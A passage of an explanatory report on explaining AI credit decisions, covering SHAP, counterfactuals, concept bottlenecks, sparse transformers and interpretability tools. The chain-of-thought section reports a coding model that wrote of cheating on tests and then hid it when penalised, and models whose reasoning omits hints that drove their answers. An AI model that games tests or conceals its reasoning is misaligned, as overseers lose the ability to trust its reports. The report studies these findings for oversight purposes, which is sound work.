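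The choice of baseline changes what Shapley values explain. McBurnett and colleagues give the example of a consumer who scores 600 when the average is 675. Measured from the average, her Shapley values add up to −75, though some may be positive. They explain why she scored below average, not why the lender refused her. Measured from the maximum of 850, they account for 250 lost points. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for a baseline close to the pass mark, because a refusal letter should tell an applicant where she fell short of approval.

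Splitting joint effects can keep the most useful reason out of a letter explaining a credit refusal. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and card use, so a letter with room for two reasons names missed payments and enquiries. Correcting the card-use figure alone would remove the full 4, but the letter would give the applicant no reason to check whether that figure was wrong.

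Measuring the effect of each input separately does not always work. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad for an applicant, correcting only one changes nothing, so this method would not attribute the penalty to either factor.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation might read: "With $2,000 less debt you would have been accepted." To find one, the software looks for the smallest change that would alter the decision:

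minimise distance(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) ≥ cut-off

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *x*′ the altered data and *f* the model. The company has to define distance, which means deciding whether $2,000 of debt is a smaller change than an extra year in a job. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) tested counterfactual explanations on a public set of German credit records with 20 inputs. With a common type of black-box model, every applicant had more than 100 different explanations.

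The lender can at least check each of them easily. For example, it can take $2,000 off the debt, run the model again and see whether it accepts the applicant. But she will probably assume that paying off $3,000 would work too. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) warns that such natural readings can be false for a complex model, which may refuse her again after a larger improvement. A monotonic constraint on debt would make her assumption safe, provided that nothing else in her file changed and the lender kept the same model and cut-off.

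### How often the methods disagree

Rudin objects that post-hoc explanations never match the black box perfectly. The mismatch is hard to measure because nobody knows the true explanation to compare them with, so researchers have often compared explanation methods with one another.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, 21 of whom had seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in the other. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods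 disagreed more on the German credit records, which have more inputs, and their disagreement on neural networks was similar to or greater than that on logistic regression. In 86 per cent of responses to a separate survey, practitioners either settled disagreements by an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of the methods calculate different quantities. LIME estimates the slope of the model's output near the applicant's data, while SHAP divides the difference between her output and a baseline among the features. This defends the mathematics well, but a refused applicant sees only a list of reasons and won't know which quantity determined their order.

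A readable model allows a better test because its true workings are known. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied KernelSHAP and LIME to a readable model of heart disease and compared their rankings of the inputs with the model's own. KernelSHAP put about 86 per cent of pairs of inputs in the right order with 25 samples and about 93 per cent with 500. LIME stayed at about 81 per cent regardless of the number of samples, and its ten strongest inputs included only about six of the true ten. The rankings describe the model as a whole, so this comparison doesn't measure how often the reasons given to one person would be wrong.

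Small changes in how a company prepares its data also affect the numbers in an explanation. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted ages into bands while holding the classifier fixed. In 45 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP values changed substantially but the decision did not. The rankings of the inputs barely moved, which is reassuring where letters list factors without numbers. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next.

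Even the tests of faithfulness can conflict. One common test keeps only the factors that an explanation names and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another removes those factors and checks whether the output changes. Take the penalty that applies when either of two factors is bad. If both are bad, an explanation that names only one passes the first test, because that factor alone triggers the penalty, but fails the second, because the other factor still triggers it. Shanklin and colleagues proved that three standard measures can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. A company that advertises "faithful" explanations should therefore say which test it used.

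A faithful explanation may still depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. They found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, a lender retrains the same model 20 times from different random starting points. SHAP ranks income first about half the time and the ratio of debt to income first the other half, because the models differ, even though it describes each one correctly. Averaging the values over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking stable, but it leaves some inputs tied and no longer describes the one model that refused the applicant. Readable models have the same problem, because a linear formula can also put its weight on either of two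 correlated inputs.

### Mathematical limits

An applicant who reads that debt lowered her score will want to know whether less debt would raise it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP values cannot in general show this for models as flexible as neural networks. Their theorem covers every method whose values add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and the baseline, and that treats inputs separately when the model does.

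A model with a single input shows why. Suppose the score depends only on debt, the average score is 60 and the applicant's is 50. The Shapley value of debt is 50 − 60 = −10, however the score varies at other levels of debt. In one model, her score might rise as soon as she pays off some debt. In another, it might first fall to 45 and recover only when she has paid off half. Both models give the same explanation, so she can't learn from it whether paying off a little debt would raise or lower her score.

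The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee for every possible model, and methods might do better on real ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could be used to tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP did little better than random guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case being explained did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known beforehand which datasets those would be.

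Linear models are exempt, because each input has the same effect everywhere. For other models, the researchers recommend asking a precise question and running the model many times to answer it. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs and detect more than 90 per cent of the cases where it is.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if, for someone who already knows the decision, it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced that decision. By this definition, SHAP explanations are uninformative about decision trees in general but informative about shallow ones. Counterfactuals become informative if there is a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change. A company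 can make its explanations more informative by also disclosing a property of the model, such as its smoothness, or by guaranteeing that an explanation holds for similar cases. The company can guarantee such a property much more easily if it imposed that property before training.

### Equifax's comparison of reason codes

McBurnett and colleagues reached a similar view from the credit industry. They used the points-below-maximum method to compare reason codes from their two networks for subprime car loans, one with monotonic constraints and one without. They found that 99.79 per cent of the unconstrained network's codes differed in content or order from the constrained network's.

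That figure is a poor measure of faithfulness. The networks were different models and scored people differently, so their reasons should differ too. With 56 inputs there are almost nine million possible ordered lists of four reasons, so exact matches would be rare even between two good models. Equifax also sells the constrained network, NeuroDecision, and treats its codes as the correct answers.

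When the researchers applied SHAP to the unconstrained network, the main reason for one consumer's score implied that owing more would improve it, although the consumer still owed 98 per cent of an instalment loan. The researchers also tested an XGBoost model built on data from 45,000 customers of a European lender. It was about as accurate as NeuroDecision, but SHAP showed that it counted high loan payments relative to income in one customer's favour.

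McBurnett and colleagues call such explanations nonsensical. But SHAP may have correctly described illogical models, and if so, the lender learned something it needed to know. The researchers also trace the problem to the model: "It is how the model is built that allows it to be explained."

### What refused applicants learn

John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group got no explanation. The second saw the points system of a readable model with six inputs. The other two got Shapley values or counterfactuals for a neural network. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether they could now change their application to get the loan, then answered factual questions, two on each topic:

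| | No explanation | Points system | Shapley values | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt able to get the loan (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| Knew which changes would help (0–2) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Knew which facts had counted for or against them (0–2) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Could predict the effect of other changes (0–2) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values were the best way to tell people which facts had affected the decision. They also made people more confident that they could get the loan, but hardly improved their knowledge of how to get it. One way was to ask for a larger loan, which few people would guess. Counterfactuals helped people predict the effect of the changes they mentioned, which were to the amount and length of the loan. But they made people worse at predicting the effect of other changes than people who had read no explanation,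 perhaps because they drew attention away from the other facts.

The points system did best overall, but it used only six inputs, and a scorecard with 30 might have done less well. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts who judged SHAP charts against the GDPR disagreed. Some found the charts confusing or possibly misleading, but one thought customers would at least "know where to further inquire" and could contest a decision without understanding the explanation.

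### When the explainer and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative situations from adversarial ones. Engineers looking for a fault in their own model all want the most revealing explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan does not, because the applicant may use it to challenge the bank.

They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, so somebody has to choose among several plausible accounts. The bank chooses the model, the explanation method, its settings and the people used as the baseline. It can defend each choice, and together they let it pick reasons that suit it without stating anything false. Pointing out that LIME and SHAP measure different things does not solve this, because the bank decides which of those things to measure. A company can also deliberately make a discriminatory model's explanations look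 innocent.

Outsiders would struggle to dispute an explanation computed after training. On a set of breast cancer records, Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier on the correct labels, to 96 per cent accuracy, and another on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. An examiner who is allowed to run the model can check an explanation against it, but could instead test the model directly for discrimination.

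The argument is strongest for SHAP and LIME. It is weaker for counterfactuals, because an examiner can disprove a false one by running the model once. The law can also narrow the bank's choices, for example by prescribing a baseline near the pass mark. A bank could narrow them itself by fixing its method before making any decisions and publishing that method. Readable models also leave some discretion, since the cap on account age in a scorecard can change the main reason given in a letter. But an examiner can see that cap and work out its effect by hand.

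### Which undertakings these methods can meet

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that these methods cannot harm a model's performance, because they leave the model unchanged, and that they can explain a model already in use. The second advantage matters when a court asks about a past decision. The explanations don't have to be exact to help with debugging. If one indicates that XGBoost rewards high loan payments, an engineer can test this by varying the payments. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) recommends using explanations this way, as one signal among other checks.

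The methods come closer to meeting the undertaking on true and specific reasons than the other five in a "no black box" promise. A company can rerun the model to confirm a counterfactual before sending it, and the EU's top court suggested that this kind of explanation might be enough. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation B requires reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". That duty still stands, although Shanklin and colleagues report that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on complex algorithms in 2025. SHAP can help a lender meet the duty if the lender can justify its baseline and its treatment of joint effects. LIME is a poor choice for letters that give these reasons, because a second run may produce different ones.

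Explanations computed after training give deployers part of what they need. A bank that buys a model together with explanation software can use the explanations to answer a customer's question, but not to find out which kinds of applicant the model handles badly.

Even with post-hoc explanations, staff cannot follow how the model reaches its outputs. An employee who runs the model and then SHAP can only report what the two programs produced. Reconstructing an old decision becomes harder, since the company must also keep the explanation method, its settings, the baseline data and any random starting values. Outside examiners need access to the model, which explanations do not provide. A company that accepts a post-hoc explanation as proof of transparency will never have to reject a model as opaque, because the software can produce an explanation for any model.

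## Design choices that could make language models transparent

A lender that trains its own scorecard chooses the model's form, but one that wants a website chatbot or software to read the letters applicants send with their forms usually buys a language model whose developer has already chosen its form. Only the developer can therefore make interpretability part of the original design. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box?*, thinks even the biggest neural network can have interpretability "baked in from the beginning".

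Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The last layer produces a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output head turns this list into a score for every token that could come next. As in the lender's network, the numbers in the hidden state have no labels.

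### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A designer can attach labels by making the network base its answer on a short list of named quantities. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) did this for images. For 36,369 knee X-rays, the network first estimated ten signs that radiologists use, and a final stage graded the arthritis from those ten estimates alone. For bird photographs, it estimated 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, before naming the species. The paper reports that the estimates were accurate and the final answers were competitive with those of ordinary networks. A radiologist who disagrees with one of the ten estimates can correct it and see how the grade changes.

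Designers often train both stages together, by minimising

error in the answer + *λ* × error in the concepts

The number *λ* sets how heavily training penalizes errors in the concepts. When *λ* is low, training can improve the final answer by letting a concept no longer match its name.

This causes a problem called leakage, in which a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose the invented lender trains a network to read applicants' letters and passes one concept, "has a steady job", to a formula:

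*z* = −19 + 20 × steady job

Two applicants both have steady jobs. The network scores the first 0.99 on this concept and the second 0.91, because it learned in training that people from the second applicant's district default more often, and the score reflects this. The first applicant's *z* is 0.8, a 69 per cent chance of repayment, and the second's is −0.8, a 31 per cent chance. An analyst looking at the concept would see that both applicants almost certainly have steady jobs, but nothing about where they live.

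Rounding the concept to yes or no would prevent this, since both applicants would then score 1. It usually lowers accuracy, because rounding removes the difference between a doubtful yes and a clear one. With hundreds of concepts, even yes-or-no values can together carry information that none of the concept names describe.

The bird photographs had a related weakness. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that every training photograph of a species carried the same concept labels. A network could therefore recognise the species from its overall look, report a red wing without using the wing, and score just as well. The researchers checked which parts of the images the concepts depended on and found none that matched the concepts' meaning. They set *λ* at 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the X-rays, and acknowledged that their results depended heavily on this choice. A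 company buying a concept model would do well to ask for the value of *λ*, or at least for a test of whether the model still reports a red wing when the wing is covered.

### Steerling

A language model has to deal with far more than 112 concepts. Guide Labs, a start-up, built one with a concept layer between the last transformer layer and the output head. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe the design. Two small sets of weights read the hidden state *h*. One estimates how strongly each of *n* known concepts is present, such as "legal" or "apology", and the other does the same for *m* unknown concepts, which have no labels. Each concept also has its own vector, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. The model multiplies each concept's strength by its vector and adds up the results:

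*h̄* = Σ *k*ᵢ*K*ᵢ + Σ *u*ⱼ*U*ⱼ

Here *k* and *u* are the strengths of the known and unknown concepts, and *K* and *U* are their vectors. The output head receives only *h̄*, so the original hidden state can affect the next token only through the concepts.

The known concepts get their meaning from labels on the training text. The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, without saying where. The software therefore combines the probabilities for the individual tokens into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

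*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, then *P* = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training raises *P* for passages that carry the label, without checking that the concept activates on the right word.

The payoff comes at the output head, which only multiplies and adds. Each concept's share of a token's score is its strength times a fixed number for that concept and token, so the shares add up exactly, as points do on a scorecard. Suppose a model of this kind, reading an application, is about to write "decline":

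| Concept | Strength | Effect on "decline" at full strength | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments (known) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Formal tone (known) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Unknown concept 4,117 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

The arithmetic is complete and correct, but more than half of the score comes from a concept that nobody has named. Although the numbers are invented, the problem is built into the design. Ismail and colleagues write that the unknown concepts typically far outnumber the known ones, and they train the unknown set to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the labelled concepts. That remainder includes anything the labellers overlooked, so the model can still use an idea such as "probably an immigrant" even if they never labelled it. Guide Labs can examine unknown concepts afterwards and name some of them, but that brings back the labour and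 guesswork of interpreting a finished network.

Guide Labs' documentation for the released software also lists a small correction term to make the reconstruction more accurate, apparently in addition to the two sets of concepts. A customer should ask how much of each output depends on this term.

A larger limit is that the concept layer makes only the last step readable, while billions of ordinary weights still determine how strongly each concept registers. To find out which words in the prompt activated a concept, Ismail and colleagues use Integrated Gradients, a post-hoc method that adds up how steeply the concept's strength changes as the input moves from a blank prompt to the real one. The impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues applies to this method as it does to SHAP. So if the model registers "missed payments" for an applicant who had missed none, the lender gets the same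 sort of explanation it would get for any other black box.

Guide Labs calls the accuracy penalty from the concept layer a "fixed tax". It trained two families of models, one that writes from left to right and one that fills in masked words, in three sizes, with and without the layer. On five standard tests of language and common sense, the two models in each pair were nearly equally accurate throughout training, and the small penalty did not grow with model size. The company also reports that the larger models detected the labelled concepts as reliably as the smaller ones. These are the seller's own measurements, but they are encouraging, because a penalty that grew with size would have ruled the method out for commercial models.

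Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B*, a model with eight billion weights, in February 2026. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens and says that it performs "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more data. It is a base model, which means that it continues a text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and Guide Labs did not release the code needed to retrain it. A lender could experiment with the model but could not offer it to customers as it is.

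In a forum post about the release, also called *Steerling-8B*, a critic objected that training a model to match labelled concepts could make it look interpretable without those concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Taken literally, this is wrong about the design, since the next token's score is a sum over the concepts. But the objection has force because a concept that affects the output need not mean what its label says. This is the same leakage problem that occurs in models with shorter lists of concepts.

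Switching a concept off is a partial test. In *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), Guide Labs suppressed concepts behind harmful answers, such as instructions for making explosives, and the answers changed, which confirms that those concepts mattered. The company also claims to trace an answer to the training documents that "shaped" it. Finding documents that resemble an answer is easier than showing that they shaped it, which would require retraining the model without them.

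### Networks with most of their weights at zero

A more radical approach is to simplify the whole network so that no unreadable part remains upstream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set nearly all the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A unit with only a few connections can't easily contribute to dozens of unrelated jobs, so the constraint pushes training toward giving each unit just one.

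The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a line of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of equal overall ability. As a check, the researchers also disabled only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed.

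A Python string must end with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it, and one circuit in the model chooses the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes (units, or points where they read and write information) and 9 connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. When the string is about to end, attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. The sign of that value determines which mark the model writes. This explanation is complete, and a patient reader could check it by hand.

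The second circuit closes Python lists, using one bracket for a simple list and two for a list inside another list. The model detects every opening bracket and averages this signal over all the text so far. If the average is high enough, it closes two brackets. Understanding this mechanism makes it possible to predict its errors. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens average 0.2, but in 40 tokens they average 0.05, which may fall below the threshold. As predicted, the model failed when Gao and colleagues gave it long lists. They also made it close two brackets when only one was needed, by placing a comment with unmatched brackets before a simple list. Long lists caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability too.

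Researchers predicted a language model's mistakes before observing them, which most explanations of black boxes don't make possible. This is the best evidence so far that inspecting a language model can show how it makes decisions.

Even so, the readable parts were small and took a lot of work. The team studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's core channels have 283 connections, and components that the description leaves out add another 1,217. The researchers thought this circuit would be hard to trace without already knowing which task to look for. The third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, was only partly clear.

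*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights. It tested an OpenAI-style coding model, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and an ordinary model with 70 million weights. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in the ordinary models. Most weights in a sparse model are zero and need no explanation. But one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so even a correct explanation of every weight would not show how the weights combine.

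Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, in training and in use, than ordinary models of the same ability. If an ordinary model answers a customer for a tenth of a cent, a sparse one would cost between 10 cents and a dollar. Making a network larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but the team had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The researchers do not expect the method ever to produce a readable frontier model. They also say that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description, in which case cheaper computing would not help.

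Researchers have suggested using sparse models as a guide to ordinary ones. In a first trial, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type. This approach might be practical for a narrow but important behaviour, such as refusing a dangerous request.

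### Keeping the reasoning in written language

Many recent language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. If that text accurately records how the model reached its answer, any reader can follow it, and the developer's main job is to keep it accurate. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Tomek Korbak and colleagues from several leading laboratories, makes this case.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must put some of its reasoning on hard problems into text. Its fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can take in sequence before it produces a token, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. The researchers call this opportunity to read a model's reasoning fragile because a developer could lose it in several ways. Training that rewards only the final answer may let the text drift into shorthand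 that people cannot read. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good may produce text that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. A new architecture might pass long lists of numbers from step to step instead of words.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it would cheat on the tests. When they penalised it for such remarks, it went on cheating but often stopped mentioning it. Whether to penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning is therefore a design choice, like the number of layers, though customers can't tell from the finished product which choice the developer made.

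In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out what drove its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 per cent of the time. These models date from early 2025, and the rate may well differ in current ones, so a buyer should ask for the figure for the exact version on offer.

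The two results are compatible. A hint is simple enough for a model to use in a single pass through its layers, without writing it down. Korbak's argument covers problems that need too many steps for a single pass. But many of the decisions that companies must legally explain need few steps. A model can sort a job application into "interview" or "reject", and react to a foreign name, without a long chain of steps. Its written reasoning is likely to be least reliable for this kind of decision.

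A model's written reasoning can still be very useful for debugging. In a comment on Schliesser's *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a philosopher's essay on why the failures of language models are hard to trace, one reader described testing a content filter that let through stories implying an attraction between characters. The filter's reasoning showed that it had recognized the implication, but that its instructions mentioned only explicit sex. The tester could fix this by rewriting the instruction and confirm the diagnosis by running the filter again. Staff can safely use written reasoning this way, as a suggestion about what to test, but a company that copies it into a refusal letter has no such way to check it.

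### Reading the internals of a finished model

Developers who make none of these choices can still try to read an ordinary model after training. The field is called mechanistic interpretability, and one of its main tools is the feature dictionary. Since a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, researchers train a second, much wider network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal state *h* as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list:

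*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a direction, and each *a* is how strongly that direction is present. Training keeps most of the *a*s at zero, in the hope that each direction will represent one recognisable thing. In 2024 Anthropic built dictionaries with up to 34 million of these directions, called features, for one of its Claude models. One feature represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers increased its strength, the model mentioned the bridge in almost everything it wrote.

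The formula resembles Steerling's, but Steerling's output has to pass through its concepts, whereas an ordinary model runs without the dictionary. The "≈" is there because the dictionary leaves out some of what the model uses. When OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced part of GPT-4's internal state with the dictionary's version, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

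Circuit tracing links features into a diagram of how the model got from a prompt to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, instead of the two paths it had actually used.

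The researchers estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao and colleagues list further problems in their review of earlier work. Circuit tracing does not fully explain why attention gives weight to some earlier tokens and not others. The links between features are noisy when taken over all prompts, so researchers have to draw a new diagram for each prompt. An earlier method based on dictionaries produced circuits with thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections, which hardly anyone could read. Gao and colleagues also warn that such diagrams may partly reflect the researchers' choice of features, not only what the model does.

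In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work" (quoted by Chicago Booth). In the same essay he set a goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This goal is more modest than it sounds, because a person can detect a problem without explaining every decision, much as a doctor can detect a fever without knowing its cause. But a method that gives insight into a quarter of prompts is still far from meeting it. Researchers may meet the goal, but a company should not sign contracts on the assumption that they will.

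Banks have begun to take an interest in detection. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026), a Risk.net podcast, two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. These tools suit monitoring better than explaining decisions to customers, because monitoring can tolerate errors that a letter explaining a refusal can't. If a feature that usually accompanies invented figures became active while a model was drafting a report, the bank could send the draft to a person, who would lose only a few minutes if the alarm was false. Monitoring also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so a bank needs either a model it can run itself or a supplier willing to provide them.

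### Horvitz and West's warning

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* that time is running out to keep AI intelligible. They wrote that without a sustained effort, people may come to depend on "systems that we can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises two sources of opacity that Horvitz and West describe, both newer than the size of the models. Operational opacity arises when AI systems design and refine other AI systems, so that people see the results improve without knowing what changed. Interactional opacity arises when AI agents communicate with one another and their messages drift away from language people can follow. Horvitz and West recommend that systems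 that help build other systems also produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine, and that researchers encourage agents to communicate in readable forms. They also worry that people "will gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

The first of these matters for choosing a readable design, because if an AI system picks the architecture, the developer, let alone the customer, may no longer know what choices it has made. The editorial's remedy has a weakness, though, because an AI system's explanation of its own work is a form of written reasoning, and the hint experiments show how much such text can leave out.

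In a reply titled *When the Creation Becomes Opaque*, Pettersen (2026) accepts the warning but thinks complete technical transparency is probably out of reach. Pettersen instead calls a system intelligible if people can investigate it, challenge it and hold someone accountable at the level that matters for its use. They should be able to ask what information an assessment rests on, what the designers set the system to optimise, how uncertain the answer is and who is responsible for harm. This is a sensible standard for a company, but some of these questions are harder to answer than others. A company can name who is responsible, but finding out what information an assessment rests on requires looking inside the model.

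Schliesser's essay doesn't mention the editorial, but it shows why a list of responsible people is not enough. Investigators use the wreckage and flight recorder to find the cause of an air crash, and aircraft get safer as a result. When a language model contributes to a failure, investigators can see what it wrote but often can't be confident which instruction or internal state produced it, so engineers learn less from each accident. Schliesser adds that language models have no equivalent of the flight recorder. That is somewhat too strong, since a company can store every prompt and answer, but such a log doesn't record the model's internal states.

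In the discussion below the essay, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran pointed out that companies have always relied on human experts whose thinking they could not inspect. Another commenter replied that a ruler could at least send an auditor to ask officials what they had done. Officials might lie or forget, but an auditor can compare their accounts with each other and with the files, and officials who lie can lose their jobs.

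### What a deployer can still choose

A company that buys its language model can choose the supplier and how much of a decision to leave to the model, but it can't add a concept layer or remove the weights.

A company's access to a model depends mostly on its choice of supplier. If the weights are available, the company can run the model on its own computers, keep the same version for years and use feature dictionaries to monitor it, though the model may be less capable. If the company rents a model over the internet, the supplier can alter the results without warning by changing the training or the hidden instructions, as an operations researcher complained in the comments on Schliesser's essay. The company can ask for a frozen version and notice of changes. It can also ask whether the reasoning it sees is the full text or a summary, whether the developer trained against that text, and,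 when a hint changed the answer, how often the reasoning mentions it. These questions have definite answers, so they are more useful than asking whether the model is explainable.

Another option is retrieval, in which software searches a set of documents, passes the best matches to the language model and has it answer from them with citations. Suppose a bank's chatbot tells a customer that the fee for repaying a loan early is 1 per cent and cites a clause in the contract. The customer can open the clause and check the figure. She can't tell from the citation how the model produced its answer, because it may have relied on its training and found the clause afterwards. This hardly matters for a question of fact, because she can check the answer itself. It matters more when the bank asks the model to judge something, such as whether an applicant is reliable, because no document contains the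 answer.

The search step can also be a black box. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) reports that modern search models are often opaque and that small changes to a text can disrupt their results. If the search misses a clause that favours the customer, the answer may be wrong even if every citation is accurate. The paper also finds that most search models described as interpretable by design are only partly so. For example, some present a passage as the explanation for a result, but the network that selected the passage remains opaque.

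Here the deployer does have a choice at the algorithm stage. Older search formulas score a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight, so an employee can work out by hand why one document ranked above another. But these formulas miss a clause about "early settlement" when the customer writes "paying off my loan", unless someone supplies a list of synonyms. Anand and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between two search systems, one that ranked results by readable features and one that added LIME explanations to a black box. Users rated them about equally for completeness and transparency and found the first more interpretable, but it ranked results less well. For a few hundred contracts with standard wording, the loss may be small enough to accept.

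For decisions about people, a company can limit the language model to preparing inputs for a readable model. A lender might have the language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each applicant's letter, such as "Does the applicant report a steady job?", and quote the letter with each answer. A scorecard then turns the four answers and the credit file into points. This design is in effect a concept bottleneck. Because the scorecard receives only a yes or no to each question, the language model can't encode an applicant's district in the decimals of a score.

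The language model can still get the answers wrong. If it is right 95 per cent of the time on each question and its mistakes are independent, all four answers will be right for about 81 per cent of letters. It may also make more mistakes about some people, for instance if it is less likely to accept the stated jobs of applicants who write in imperfect English. The lender can test for this without understanding the language model, by having staff answer the same questions for several hundred letters, and by changing the names or grammar in a letter and putting it through the model again.

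The arrangement leaves out any information in the letters that the four questions don't cover, and a model that used the full letters might predict repayment better. But a refused applicant can get a reason she can dispute. If the lender writes that it found no evidence of a steady job, she can point to the sentence in her letter that mentions one, and a clerk can correct the entry and recalculate the score.

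## Why a readable model can leave the whole system opaque

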